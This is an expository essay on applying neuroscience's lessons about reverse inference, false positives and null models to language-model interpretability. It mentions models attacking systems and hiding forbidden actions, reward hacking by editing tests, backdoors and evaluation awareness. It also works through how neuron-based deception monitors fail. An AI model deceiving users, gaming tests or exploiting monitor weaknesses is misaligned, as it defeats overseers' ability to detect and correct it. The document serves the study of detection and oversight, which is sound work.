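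As a deduction this fails. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed a car. The argument would be valid only if nothing but the process in question ever activated the area. Wet streets are still some evidence of rain, though, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence an active area provides. If L means that a person is processing language and A that the area is active, then

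P(L | A) = P(A | L) · P(L) / [P(A | L) · P(L) + P(A | not L) · P(not L)]

Imaging studies measure P(A | L), the probability of activity given language. A reverse inference requires P(L | A), the probability of language given activity. To calculate the second from the first, a researcher also needs P(A | not L), how often the area is active without language, and the prior P(L), how likely language was before anyone saw the scan.

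Poldrack took his numbers from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He defined a 20-millimetre-wide cube in Broca's area and counted the comparisons with activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 percent). The ratio of these rates, about 2.3, is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which activity in the area multiplies the odds that a comparison involved language. Someone who began with even odds would end with odds of 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

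Even odds are too high a prior for this database, since only 27 percent of its comparisons involved language. Starting from 27 percent, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language to 45 percent (166 of 365), so most of the comparisons that activated the best-known language area did not involve language. Inactivity is even less informative, lowering the probability only to 25 percent.

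The Bayes factor fell from 4.5 to 1.7 when the width of the cube increased from 4 to 40 millimetres, presumably because a larger volume takes in more tissue with other functions. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. A neuron in a language model is a single unit, not a pool of many cells, so it could in principle be far more selective than any area in a scan.

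Poldrack cautioned that the reasons papers enter a database may bias the counts behind his estimate, and that BrainMap's categories, such as "language" and "attention", were coarser than what researchers usually want to infer. He suggested strengthening a reverse inference by looking at a set of areas instead of one, or by raising the prior with evidence from behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, for example, researchers inferred emotion from brain activity but also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save others, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

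### The insula and the iPhone

In 2011 the *New York Times* published "You Love Your iPhone, Literally", an article by the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom. He had scanned 16 people while they heard or saw a ringing iPhone. The insula, a fold of cortex that he linked to love and compassion, became active, so he concluded that they loved their phones.

The newspaper later published a letter signed by 45 neuroscientists, according to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*. Poldrack (2011) posted the uncut version online in *NYT Letter to the Editor*. It objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that studies of decisions link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

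That figure alone shows how little the scan could reveal. Suppose that love always activates the insula, the most favourable assumption for Lindstrom, and that everything else does so a third of the time. The Bayes factor is then 3, so a reader who put the chance that the participants felt love for their phones at 1 percent should raise it to about 3 percent. In *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, Yarkoni offers a more mundane explanation for the activity, which is that a sudden sound or picture attracts attention, and almost anything that attracts attention activates the insula.

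### Known tasks and large databases

Florian Hutzler, a psychologist, argued in 2014 that reverse inference can be sound when the task is known. His paper *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* points out that Poldrack's figures pooled every kind of experiment, whereas a researcher usually knows which task the person is doing and can calculate both activation rates for that task alone. Suppose an area is active in 60 percent of comparisons that involve recognizing letters and in 30 percent of all others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2. In a reading experiment, the only alternative might be looking at meaningless shapes, which activates the area 5 percent of the time. If recognizing letters still activates it 60 percent of the time, the Bayes factor is 12, which makes activation strong evidence of letter recognition in that experiment.

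Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, did not dispute Hutzler's analysis, which had by then appeared online, and pointed out that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers rarely need or use it in the cases where Hutzler had shown that it works. They use it when an area is unexpectedly active in a kind of task for which they have no earlier data.

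In 2011 Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, which collects the words in the abstracts of imaging papers and the locations of the activity they report. It can estimate, for example, how often papers that report activity at a given point in the brain mention "pain". This made reverse inferences easy to calculate, but also easy to misread. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain.

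They relied on z-scores, which measure how strong the evidence is that an area and a word are associated at all. With enough studies, even a weak association can have a very high z-score. In his reply, *Still not selective*, Yarkoni instead calculated how likely a paper is to mention pain, given activity in the disputed area. About 3.5 percent of all papers in Neurosynth mention pain, and at most points in the area, activity raises that probability to no more than 10 percent. The word "motor", which occurs in about 18 percent of papers, was a much better guess for the same area, although its z-scores there were mostly lower.

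The Neurosynth website would have shown a probability of around 85 percent for pain in that area, because its designers set the prior for every word to 50 percent so that users could compare words. The two calculations use the same evidence and differ only in the prior. A Bayes factor of 3 raises a prior of 3.5 percent to about 10 percent and a prior of 50 percent to 75 percent. Yarkoni doubts that either prior reflects how often people are in pain, but he says reverse inference requires some prior.

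Later researchers trained classifiers to recognize a mental state from the pattern across many voxels, as Haxby and colleagues had done with categories of objects. This method, called *decoding*, can be very accurate. But according to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, the accuracy usually comes from restricting the choice to a few states in one experiment, and there is little evidence that such classifiers work at other sites or with other tasks. Weiskopf argues that decoding patterns doesn't by itself answer the old worries about reverse inference. A pattern can have several causes, just as activity in a single area can, although a distinctive pattern probably has fewer.

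Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, think that mental states can be inferred from brain states in principle, but that in practice no single study can compare enough conditions to show that an area is specific to one of them. If they are right, reverse inference should work much better in a language model, where a researcher can compare as many conditions as there are texts.

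### A labelled neuron as an alarm

AI developers have a growing need for this kind of inference. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team shifted in the past year from the long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may stop being a reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

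Language models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If they answer from a record of its activations, they are making a reverse inference.

Suppose a neuron labelled "deception" fires in 90 percent of passages in which the model is deceiving its user and in 1 percent of all other passages. Its Bayes factor is 90, about 40 times that of Broca's area for language. If one passage in 10,000 is deceptive, a million passages include 100 deceptive ones, and the neuron fires in 90 of them. It also fires in 1 percent of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,089 passages in which it fires, 90 are deceptive, or 0.9 percent.

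A higher threshold helps if the neuron fires more strongly for deception than for other things. Suppose it exceeds the new threshold in 50 percent of deceptive passages and 0.01 percent of the rest. This gives 50 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so a third of the alarms are correct, but half of the deceptive passages are missed.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when a second, equally accurate neuron also fires. If the two neurons fire independently of each other within each kind of passage, both fire on 81 of the 100 deceptive passages and on about 100 of the others, so 45 percent of the alarms are correct. This applies Poldrack's suggestion to look at several brain areas at once. But two neurons with the same label may well make the same mistakes. For example, both might fire when the model summarizes a spy novel or an article about fraud.

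| Rule for raising the alarm | Deceptive passages caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One neuron, low threshold | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One neuron, high threshold | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Both neurons, with unrelated false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both neurons, when the second repeats half the false alarms of the first | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Either neuron, with unrelated false alarms | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

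The last row matters because a model may have several neurons with the same function. Watching them all catches more deception, but the false alarms add up. They also add up over time. If a neuron has a 1 percent chance of firing in each innocent passage, and an agent's record of a day's work contains 200 passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. (Imaging researchers know this as the problem of multiple comparisons.)

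An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful. In the first row, it narrows a million passages to about 10,000 and keeps 90 percent of the deceptive ones, so a slower, more expensive check would only need to cover those 10,000. But the alarm would be a poor reason to shut a model down, and even worse as proof in an investigation that the model had meant to deceive.

The prior also changes with the situation. If an auditor has other reasons to think that one passage in ten from a particular model is deceptive, 91 percent of the alarms from the same neuron, at the same low threshold, are correct. Hutzler's defence that the inference is strong when the context has already ruled out most of the alternatives therefore applies to networks too. For a model in ordinary use, nobody knows the prior very well. If one passage in 1,000 were deceptive, 8 percent of the alarms would be correct,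 and if one in 100,000 were, fewer than 0.1 percent would be.

### Neurons that detect harmful text

The neuron in that example is imaginary, but researchers have tried real ones as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on their labels, the passages that activate them most and a readout of what they contribute to the output. The detector needs no training, whereas a classifier has to learn from examples already marked as harmful or harmless.

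The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Beating keyword search suggests that the neurons respond to more than particular words, since a keyword search would do as well as a neuron that fired only for "bomb". The result also shows that labels can be good enough to find useful neurons, which is encouraging after Huang and colleagues' poor results with labels for GPT-2 XL.

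The gap to the trained classifiers is not surprising either, because a classifier can weigh many signals and set its threshold from examples, while a label only describes what usually makes a neuron fire. The judge model of Tigges and colleagues predicted a neuron's firing from its label, which is equivalent to estimating P(A | L). This doesn't measure how often the thing named in the label is present when the neuron fires.

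So labelled neurons are most attractive where there are no examples to train on. A company with 10,000 marked examples of a harmful request should probably train a classifier, but a company that has just thought of a new danger could look for a neuron with a relevant label right away.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models that had been trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is easier than using neurons as an alarm in ordinary use, because the auditor already has a reason to suspect something and has the original model as a close control.

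Harmful text is also easier to test for than deception, because a person can read a passage and decide whether it explains how to make a weapon. Deception is harder to judge from the text alone because it depends on the model's knowledge and goals, so the same words can be a lie or an honest mistake.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a detector that is always right shows only that a model's activations contain certain information, not that the model uses it. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) compares how neuroscience and neural network research reached this conclusion about probes. A *probe* is a classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activity of a brain area or a network layer.

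Neuroscientists call one version of the problem "decoding from the retina". The rest of the visual system gets its visual information only from the retina, so everything a person recognizes by sight must be recoverable from retinal activity. A powerful enough classifier could therefore find faces there, although the retina does not recognize faces. Likewise, later layers in a language model receive only what earlier layers pass on, so a powerful enough probe could find in the first layer anything that a probe finds in the last.

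Ritchie and colleagues argued in 2019 that successful decoding from brains is weak evidence about what the brain represents, and that artefacts in the data can often explain the decoding. Hu and colleagues cite an example from vision research. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people then categorize the object.

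Ravichander and colleagues tested this in language models by adding a property to a random half of the inputs. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still decode it. A network may keep information simply because nothing in training favored discarding it.

Elazar and colleagues devised a way to test whether a model uses information about a property. They trained a probe to find the property in the model's activations, removed the information the probe relied on, and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it. Even this test leaves some doubt about where the model uses the information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing information about parts of speech from an early layer will hurt performance even if the model doesn't process parts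 of speech until several layers later.

Information that a model doesn't use in one situation can still be available in another. Shone and Dunlap studied models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models gave fewer correct answers, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Whether a correlation is enough depends on the purpose. Smoke detectors work because smoke reliably accompanies fire, even though it does not cause it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, and describes probes that detect it. Such a signal can be useful for catching cheating even if the model never uses it. But "know" in the title implies more than a correlation, and explaining why a model cheated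 requires showing that changing the signal changes what the model does.

A neuron that correlates with a behavior without helping to cause it is also more likely to stop tracking that behavior in new situations. Suppose every deceptive passage in a test came from prompts asking the model to play a spy. A neuron that responds to spies would look like an excellent deception detector, but it would not activate when the model lied about having finished a task.

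### Where the true cases come from

In a language model, researchers can measure how often a labelled neuron gives a false alarm and how often it misses what its label names. Both are seldom possible with a brain scan. The false alarm rate is easier to measure. Poldrack had 3,222 comparisons, each of which required someone to run an experiment. To be 95 percent confident that a neuron gives a false alarm in fewer than one in 10,000 passages that lack what its label names, a researcher needs about 30,000 such passages in a row without a false alarm, and a computer can process those quickly.

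The researcher also hardly needs to mark which passages are deceptive. If only one passage in 10,000 is deceptive, the imaginary neuron with the low threshold fires in 1.009 percent of unsorted text, so treating every firing as a false alarm gives almost exactly the true false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This doesn't work with the high threshold, because a third of the firings are on deceptive passages, but the researcher then has only 150 firings per million passages to check.

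The share of deceptive passages that the alarm catches is much harder to measure, because someone has to supply passages known to be deceptive. A neuron chosen by its label needs no examples for training, but it still needs them for testing, just as a classifier does. If there are 20 such passages and the neuron fires in 18, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. The passages must also be found without using the neuron. If researchers find them by following up its alarms, the sample will leave out the ones it missed, and it will seem to catch everything.

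Reward hacking often leaves a record to check, such as a test that the model edited so that its code would pass. A hidden intention leaves no such record if the model never acts on it, and asking the model is little use when the question is whether it deceives people. Neuroscientists can't see a mental process directly either, but they have one advantage. They can ask people to read a sentence or remember a face, and can reasonably assume that most of them do.

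Researchers can sometimes get around this by combining different kinds of evidence, as in the study of moral dilemmas. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. They checked such cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is especially informative because researchers can make a scenario look less like a test and predict that the description should change too. Agreement between methods makes the interpretation more credible, though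 it can't show how many cases all of them missed.

Researchers can instead create true cases by instructing a model to lie or by training one with a known hidden behaviour, as in the models that Shone and Dunlap audited. Such cases are plentiful and their labels are certain. But a model that lies because someone told it to may differ internally from one that lies for a purpose of its own, so a neuron that responds to the first kind of lie might not respond to the second. Poldrack's reply to Hutzler applies here because the error rates hold for the task in which someone measured them, but people want to use the neuron in situations they did not foresee.

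## The dead salmon scan and false findings in random networks

An alarm built on a labelled neuron is useful only if the neuron's connection with its label is real. Anyone who searches hundreds of thousands of neurons for one that matches a concept will find some that match by chance. Brain imaging has the same problem with voxels, and one team demonstrated it by scanning a dead salmon.

### Sixteen active voxels in a dead fish

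Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rest periods in between, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods, as they would have done with a human volunteer.

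A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests at this threshold, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because standard processing blends each voxel with its neighbours, which makes false positives cluster. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, of which about 130 would pass by chance.

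Researchers usually correct for this in one of two ways. One limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in the scan. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with an overall rate of 5 percent, a voxel in the salmon scan would need a p-value below about 0.000006 to count as active. The other limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active. Bennett and colleagues tried both, controlling the family-wise rate with a method that allows for the similarity of neighbouring voxels. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 percent.

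All the major software packages already offered these corrections. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant *NeuroImage* studies from 2008 used them, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. Many others relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, which does not control the error rate. A threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels will almost always produce a cluster from pure noise.

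### Choosing voxels and measuring them on the same data

A correction for multiple comparisons limits how many voxels pass by chance. It doesn't make the measured effects in the surviving voxels accurate. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, became suspicious of correlations that seemed too high to be possible. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation:

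observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for voxels. With those limits, even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.74, yet one paper reported 0.88 and another 0.96.

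Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel with the behaviour of interest, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Using the same method, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87 between the temperature on an Alaskan island and share prices in New York. They had searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, so the result gives no reason to expect the chosen stocks to follow the temperature on later days.

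They also simulated the procedure with random numbers for 10 people and 10,000 voxels. With so few people, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to pass a one-sided threshold of 0.01. About 100 voxels will do so by chance, and all of them will appear strongly related to the behaviour.

In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. At a significance threshold of 0.001, a correlation must exceed about 0.85 to pass in a sample of ten people, but only about 0.1 in a sample of 1,000. So in a small study, a stricter correction for multiple comparisons removes more false voxels but exaggerates the effects in the voxels that pass.

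Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this kind of error "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They found at least one case in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, but did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

In their own demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers chose voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It appeared to identify both the task and the category of object with over 90 percent accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50 percent, which is chance. On the real scans, accuracy for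 the task also fell to chance, so that finding was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the category fell only to about 75 percent, which means the classifier was detecting a real effect that the first analysis had exaggerated.

### Seventy analyses of one data set

Results can also depend on who does the analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). The teams disagreed widely on most of the questions.

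*Go Figure* points out that a large group of the teams in this study had produced strongly correlated maps before applying a threshold, although people often cite the study as evidence that imaging results are arbitrary. With a threshold of 3.1, two teams that measured 3.0 and 3.2 in the same region would give opposite answers. Two labelling pipelines would disagree in much the same way if they scored a neuron's label at 0.79 and 0.81 and reported only labels above 0.8. Publishing the score for every neuron would show that the pipelines nearly agreed.

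### The same arithmetic with 458,752 neurons

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons related to deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. The researcher correlates each neuron's activation with whether a passage is deceptive, and keeps the neurons with a p-value below 0.001. Even if no neuron were related to deception, about 459 would pass by chance.

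The share of false findings on the list depends on how many neurons really are related to deception. If 2,000 are and they all pass, about 19 percent of the neurons on the list are there by chance. If only 20 are, the share rises to about 96 percent. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about one in nine million. A neuron would then need a correlation of about 0.31 to pass with 300 passages, but only about 0.03 with 30,000. The correction could hide real effects in a small brain study, but it would hide few in a language model tested on enough text.

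On very large amounts of text, p-values become as uninformative as the Neurosynth z-scores for pain. With 10 million passages, a correlation of 0.002 would pass even the corrected threshold, so the researcher has to judge neurons by the size of the correlation instead.

Double dipping remains a danger even when the researcher picks only the best neuron. The table shows the highest correlation we should expect among 458,752 neurons unrelated to the concept, if their activations are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

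| Passages used to choose the neuron | Its correlation on those passages | Its expected correlation on fresh passages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

Neurons that rarely fire can reach even higher correlations by chance. If only one of 100 passages is deceptive, any neuron that happens to fire only on that passage will have a correlation of 1 with deception.

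The same inflation affects label scores. Suppose a pipeline writes 25 candidate labels for a neuron, all of which would score 0.50 on a very large sample. On a small sample, their scores might vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 25 would then score about 0.70 on average, but the same label would average 0.50 on a fresh sample.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious case, in which researchers sort recorded neurons by their activity before some manipulation. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active, partly because some of them were quiet only by chance. Someone comparing a language model before and after further training could make the same mistake by using different passages each time. A cell in an animal rarely responds exactly the same way twice, but a model's activations on a given passage are repeatable, so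 running the same passages through both versions removes this source of noise.

### A random network and film reviews

Correcting the statistics would have prevented the false finding in the salmon scan, but Méloux and colleagues argue that this is not enough for neural networks. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

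The simplest example from Méloux and colleagues is an untrained BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05. They expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, so neither multiple comparisons nor double dipping explains the probe's success.

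This is probably because the information was already in the input, as it is when faces are decoded from the retina. Even if BERT's word vectors are random, "terrible" gets the same vector every time. The average over a sentence therefore retains some trace of its words, and a probe can learn which traces tend to occur in bad reviews.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. They run the same analysis on B random copies and calculate

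p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies do at least as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. They applied this test to probes for sentiment in trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend. This particular probe, applied to averaged activations, is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may still have done so.

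They also tested probes for parts of speech. Only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies, and their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over guessing, the usual comparison.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. For the label of a single neuron, they would look something like this:

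- *Estimation error*: the researcher used too little text or did not correct for the number of neurons, so another sample would give another label.
- *Misspecification*: no label of the permitted kind fits well, as when a pipeline allows one short phrase for a neuron with three unrelated triggers.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible labels fit the evidence equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measured whether the neuron responds to Colorado but claims that the model uses it to recall facts about Colorado.

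The false findings in the random BERT come from both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. More text and better statistics reduce the estimation error, and testing the same method on randomized copies of a model reveals much of the mismatch.

### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can produce the same illusion. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A judge then used each label to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

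Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test was not simply too easy. The labels depended on some consistent structure in the text, but not on anything the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest that this structure survives random weights. Suppose each token activates a few of many possible features, listed in z, and the columns of a matrix D give the direction of each feature. The network's input is then x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

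Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same and still has only a few active features. An autoencoder could therefore recover much the same features from Wx as from x. For example, if the token "Colorado" always produces the same vector, a random layer always turns it into the same new vector. An autoencoder can learn the new vector's direction, and the label "the word Colorado" will be correct.

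This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in a transformer. In small experiments, a random two-layer network kept the sparse structure of its input and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. In random networks, many features responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight tokens. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, but they do not claim that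 autoencoders find nothing of value there. The problem also depends on the setting, since scores did separate trained from random networks in the one-layer models of *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models.

The result applies less directly to neurons. An autoencoder is trained, so it can search a random network for the direction of each token, while a random neuron's weights are set by chance. Such a neuron would probably fire for a handful of unrelated tokens and be hard to label. If so, comparing Cammarata's 90 percent with the same figure for a random copy of Qwen3-32B would test his claim better than similar comparisons have tested autoencoder scores. A figure of 10 percent in the random copy would support his claim, but 80 percent would suggest that the labelling method finds a main job for almost any neuron, even a random one.

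### Random copies and fresh text

Systems that lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for, such as the salmon and the random BERT, serve as null models. Neuroscientists have some better ones than the salmon, such as scans of people at rest, doing no task. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* reports that a test on such scans showed that popular analysis methods produced far too many false positives. These scans are a good check on the statistics, but they cannot show which patterns come from learning, because a resting brain retains what it has learned. Showing that would require the same brain with its connections scrambled.

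Researchers can easily scramble a network, and they can choose what to scramble. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters, and randomizing a single layer tests what that layer contributes. Rotating the activations tests whether the neurons' axes are special, much as Tigges and colleagues did with random directions.

Méloux and colleagues show why it matters which weights are randomized, using a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. They kept the model's trained token vectors and randomized all the later layers. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the outputs of the random layers still accounted for about 38 percent. The probe did clearly better on the last layers of the trained model than on the random ones, so the later layers had learned something about geography,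 but much of what the probe found was already in the token vectors. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with a copy in which every weight was randomized, they would have credited all of the probe's success to the model without learning where it came from.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, similarly urges neuroscientists to test each proposed discovery against a model that already includes what is known. He estimates that more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade may have presented known facts as new discoveries.

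Testing neurons against random copies of the model still requires correcting for multiple comparisons. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 458,752 neurons would take about nine million copies. A better method is to count how often the highest-scoring neuron in a random copy beats the highest-scoring neuron in the trained model. This accounts for the number of neurons searched, and 100 copies are plenty. It also avoids matching individual neurons between models, since neuron 2,760 in a random copy has no particular relationship to neuron 2,760 in the trained model.

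Researchers can avoid double dipping just as easily for most labels by testing them on fresh text. A neuroscientist can split a data set in half, as Vul and colleagues recommend, but each half then contains less evidence. A language model researcher who has chosen a Colorado neuron on one million passages can test it on another million. But confirmed examples of behaviours such as deception are scarce, so a language model researcher studying them may be no better off than a neuroscientist with ten volunteers.

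### Explanations that fit equally well

Neither remedy helps much when two explanations both describe something the network really learned. Take the earlier example of a neuron that fires when time is running out, and most strongly for chess clocks. Both "chess" and "running out of time" would probably fit it better than they fit any random copy, and fresh passages about chess would confirm both labels. To tell them apart, the researcher has to think of the second label and then find text for which the two predict different activity, such as a passage about a late train.

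Méloux and colleagues think this problem, non-identifiability, is the most serious of the four they describe, and they show that it also affects experiments that intervene on a network. In their example, two components both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Suppose neurons A and B both fire for Colorado, and either is enough to make the model say "Denver". Three explanations are possible: the model uses A, it uses B, or it uses whichever is on.

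A common test keeps only the neurons named in an explanation and switches off the rest. The explanations that the model uses only A, only B, or both all pass, because A alone, B alone and the pair each produce "Denver" at the right times. Preferring the simplest explanation is worse, because it rules out the correct one, that the model uses both, and doesn't distinguish between the other two. Switching A on in a text unrelated to Colorado is more informative. The model outputs "Denver", which contradicts the explanation that it uses only B. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that it uses only A.

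In this example the researcher knows which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant pathways may work in some contexts and not others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report every explanation that still fits instead of picking one. They also think the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, so there is no single correct account of a network. Researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

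A researcher with full access to a network can run any one of these experiments, but not all of them. The 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out for the question about Dallas have about 8.4 million combinations of on and off, which a computer could work through for one prompt. They picked those 23 from a set of 257 neurons, which has about 10⁷⁷ combinations, too many to test.

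## Lesion studies and switching neurons off

Broca could study only the brain damage that his patients happened to have. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model needs a particular neuron can switch that neuron off, run the model again, and switch it back on. Both then have to explain why an ability was lost or why nothing happened. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through brain damage, have found that the obvious explanation is often wrong.

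### What a double dissociation shows

When brain damage takes away one ability and spares another, the damaged tissue may have served both. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, illustrate this with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running puts greater demands on the knee than walking does. Similarly, a language model that can still add two-digit numbers after an ablation, but not four-digit ones, hasn't necessarily lost a component used only for long sums.

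In a *double dissociation*, damage to one brain region impairs one task and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. The standard example, given in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that lesions in Broca's area impair speaking, while lesions in Wernicke's area impair understanding speech. If speaking were simply the harder task, no lesion should impair understanding and leave speaking intact.

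In practice, patients usually do badly on both tasks and worse on one. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two people with reading problems after brain damage, known as CAV and PW. CAV could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones.

Different amounts of damage to a single system can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a patient with light damage scores 70 on task 1 and 90 on task 2, and a patient with heavy damage scores 40 and 20. The first patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the second does the reverse, but the first has the higher score on both tasks. This explanation doesn't fit CAV and PW, because CAV read more abstract words than PW but fewer concrete words.

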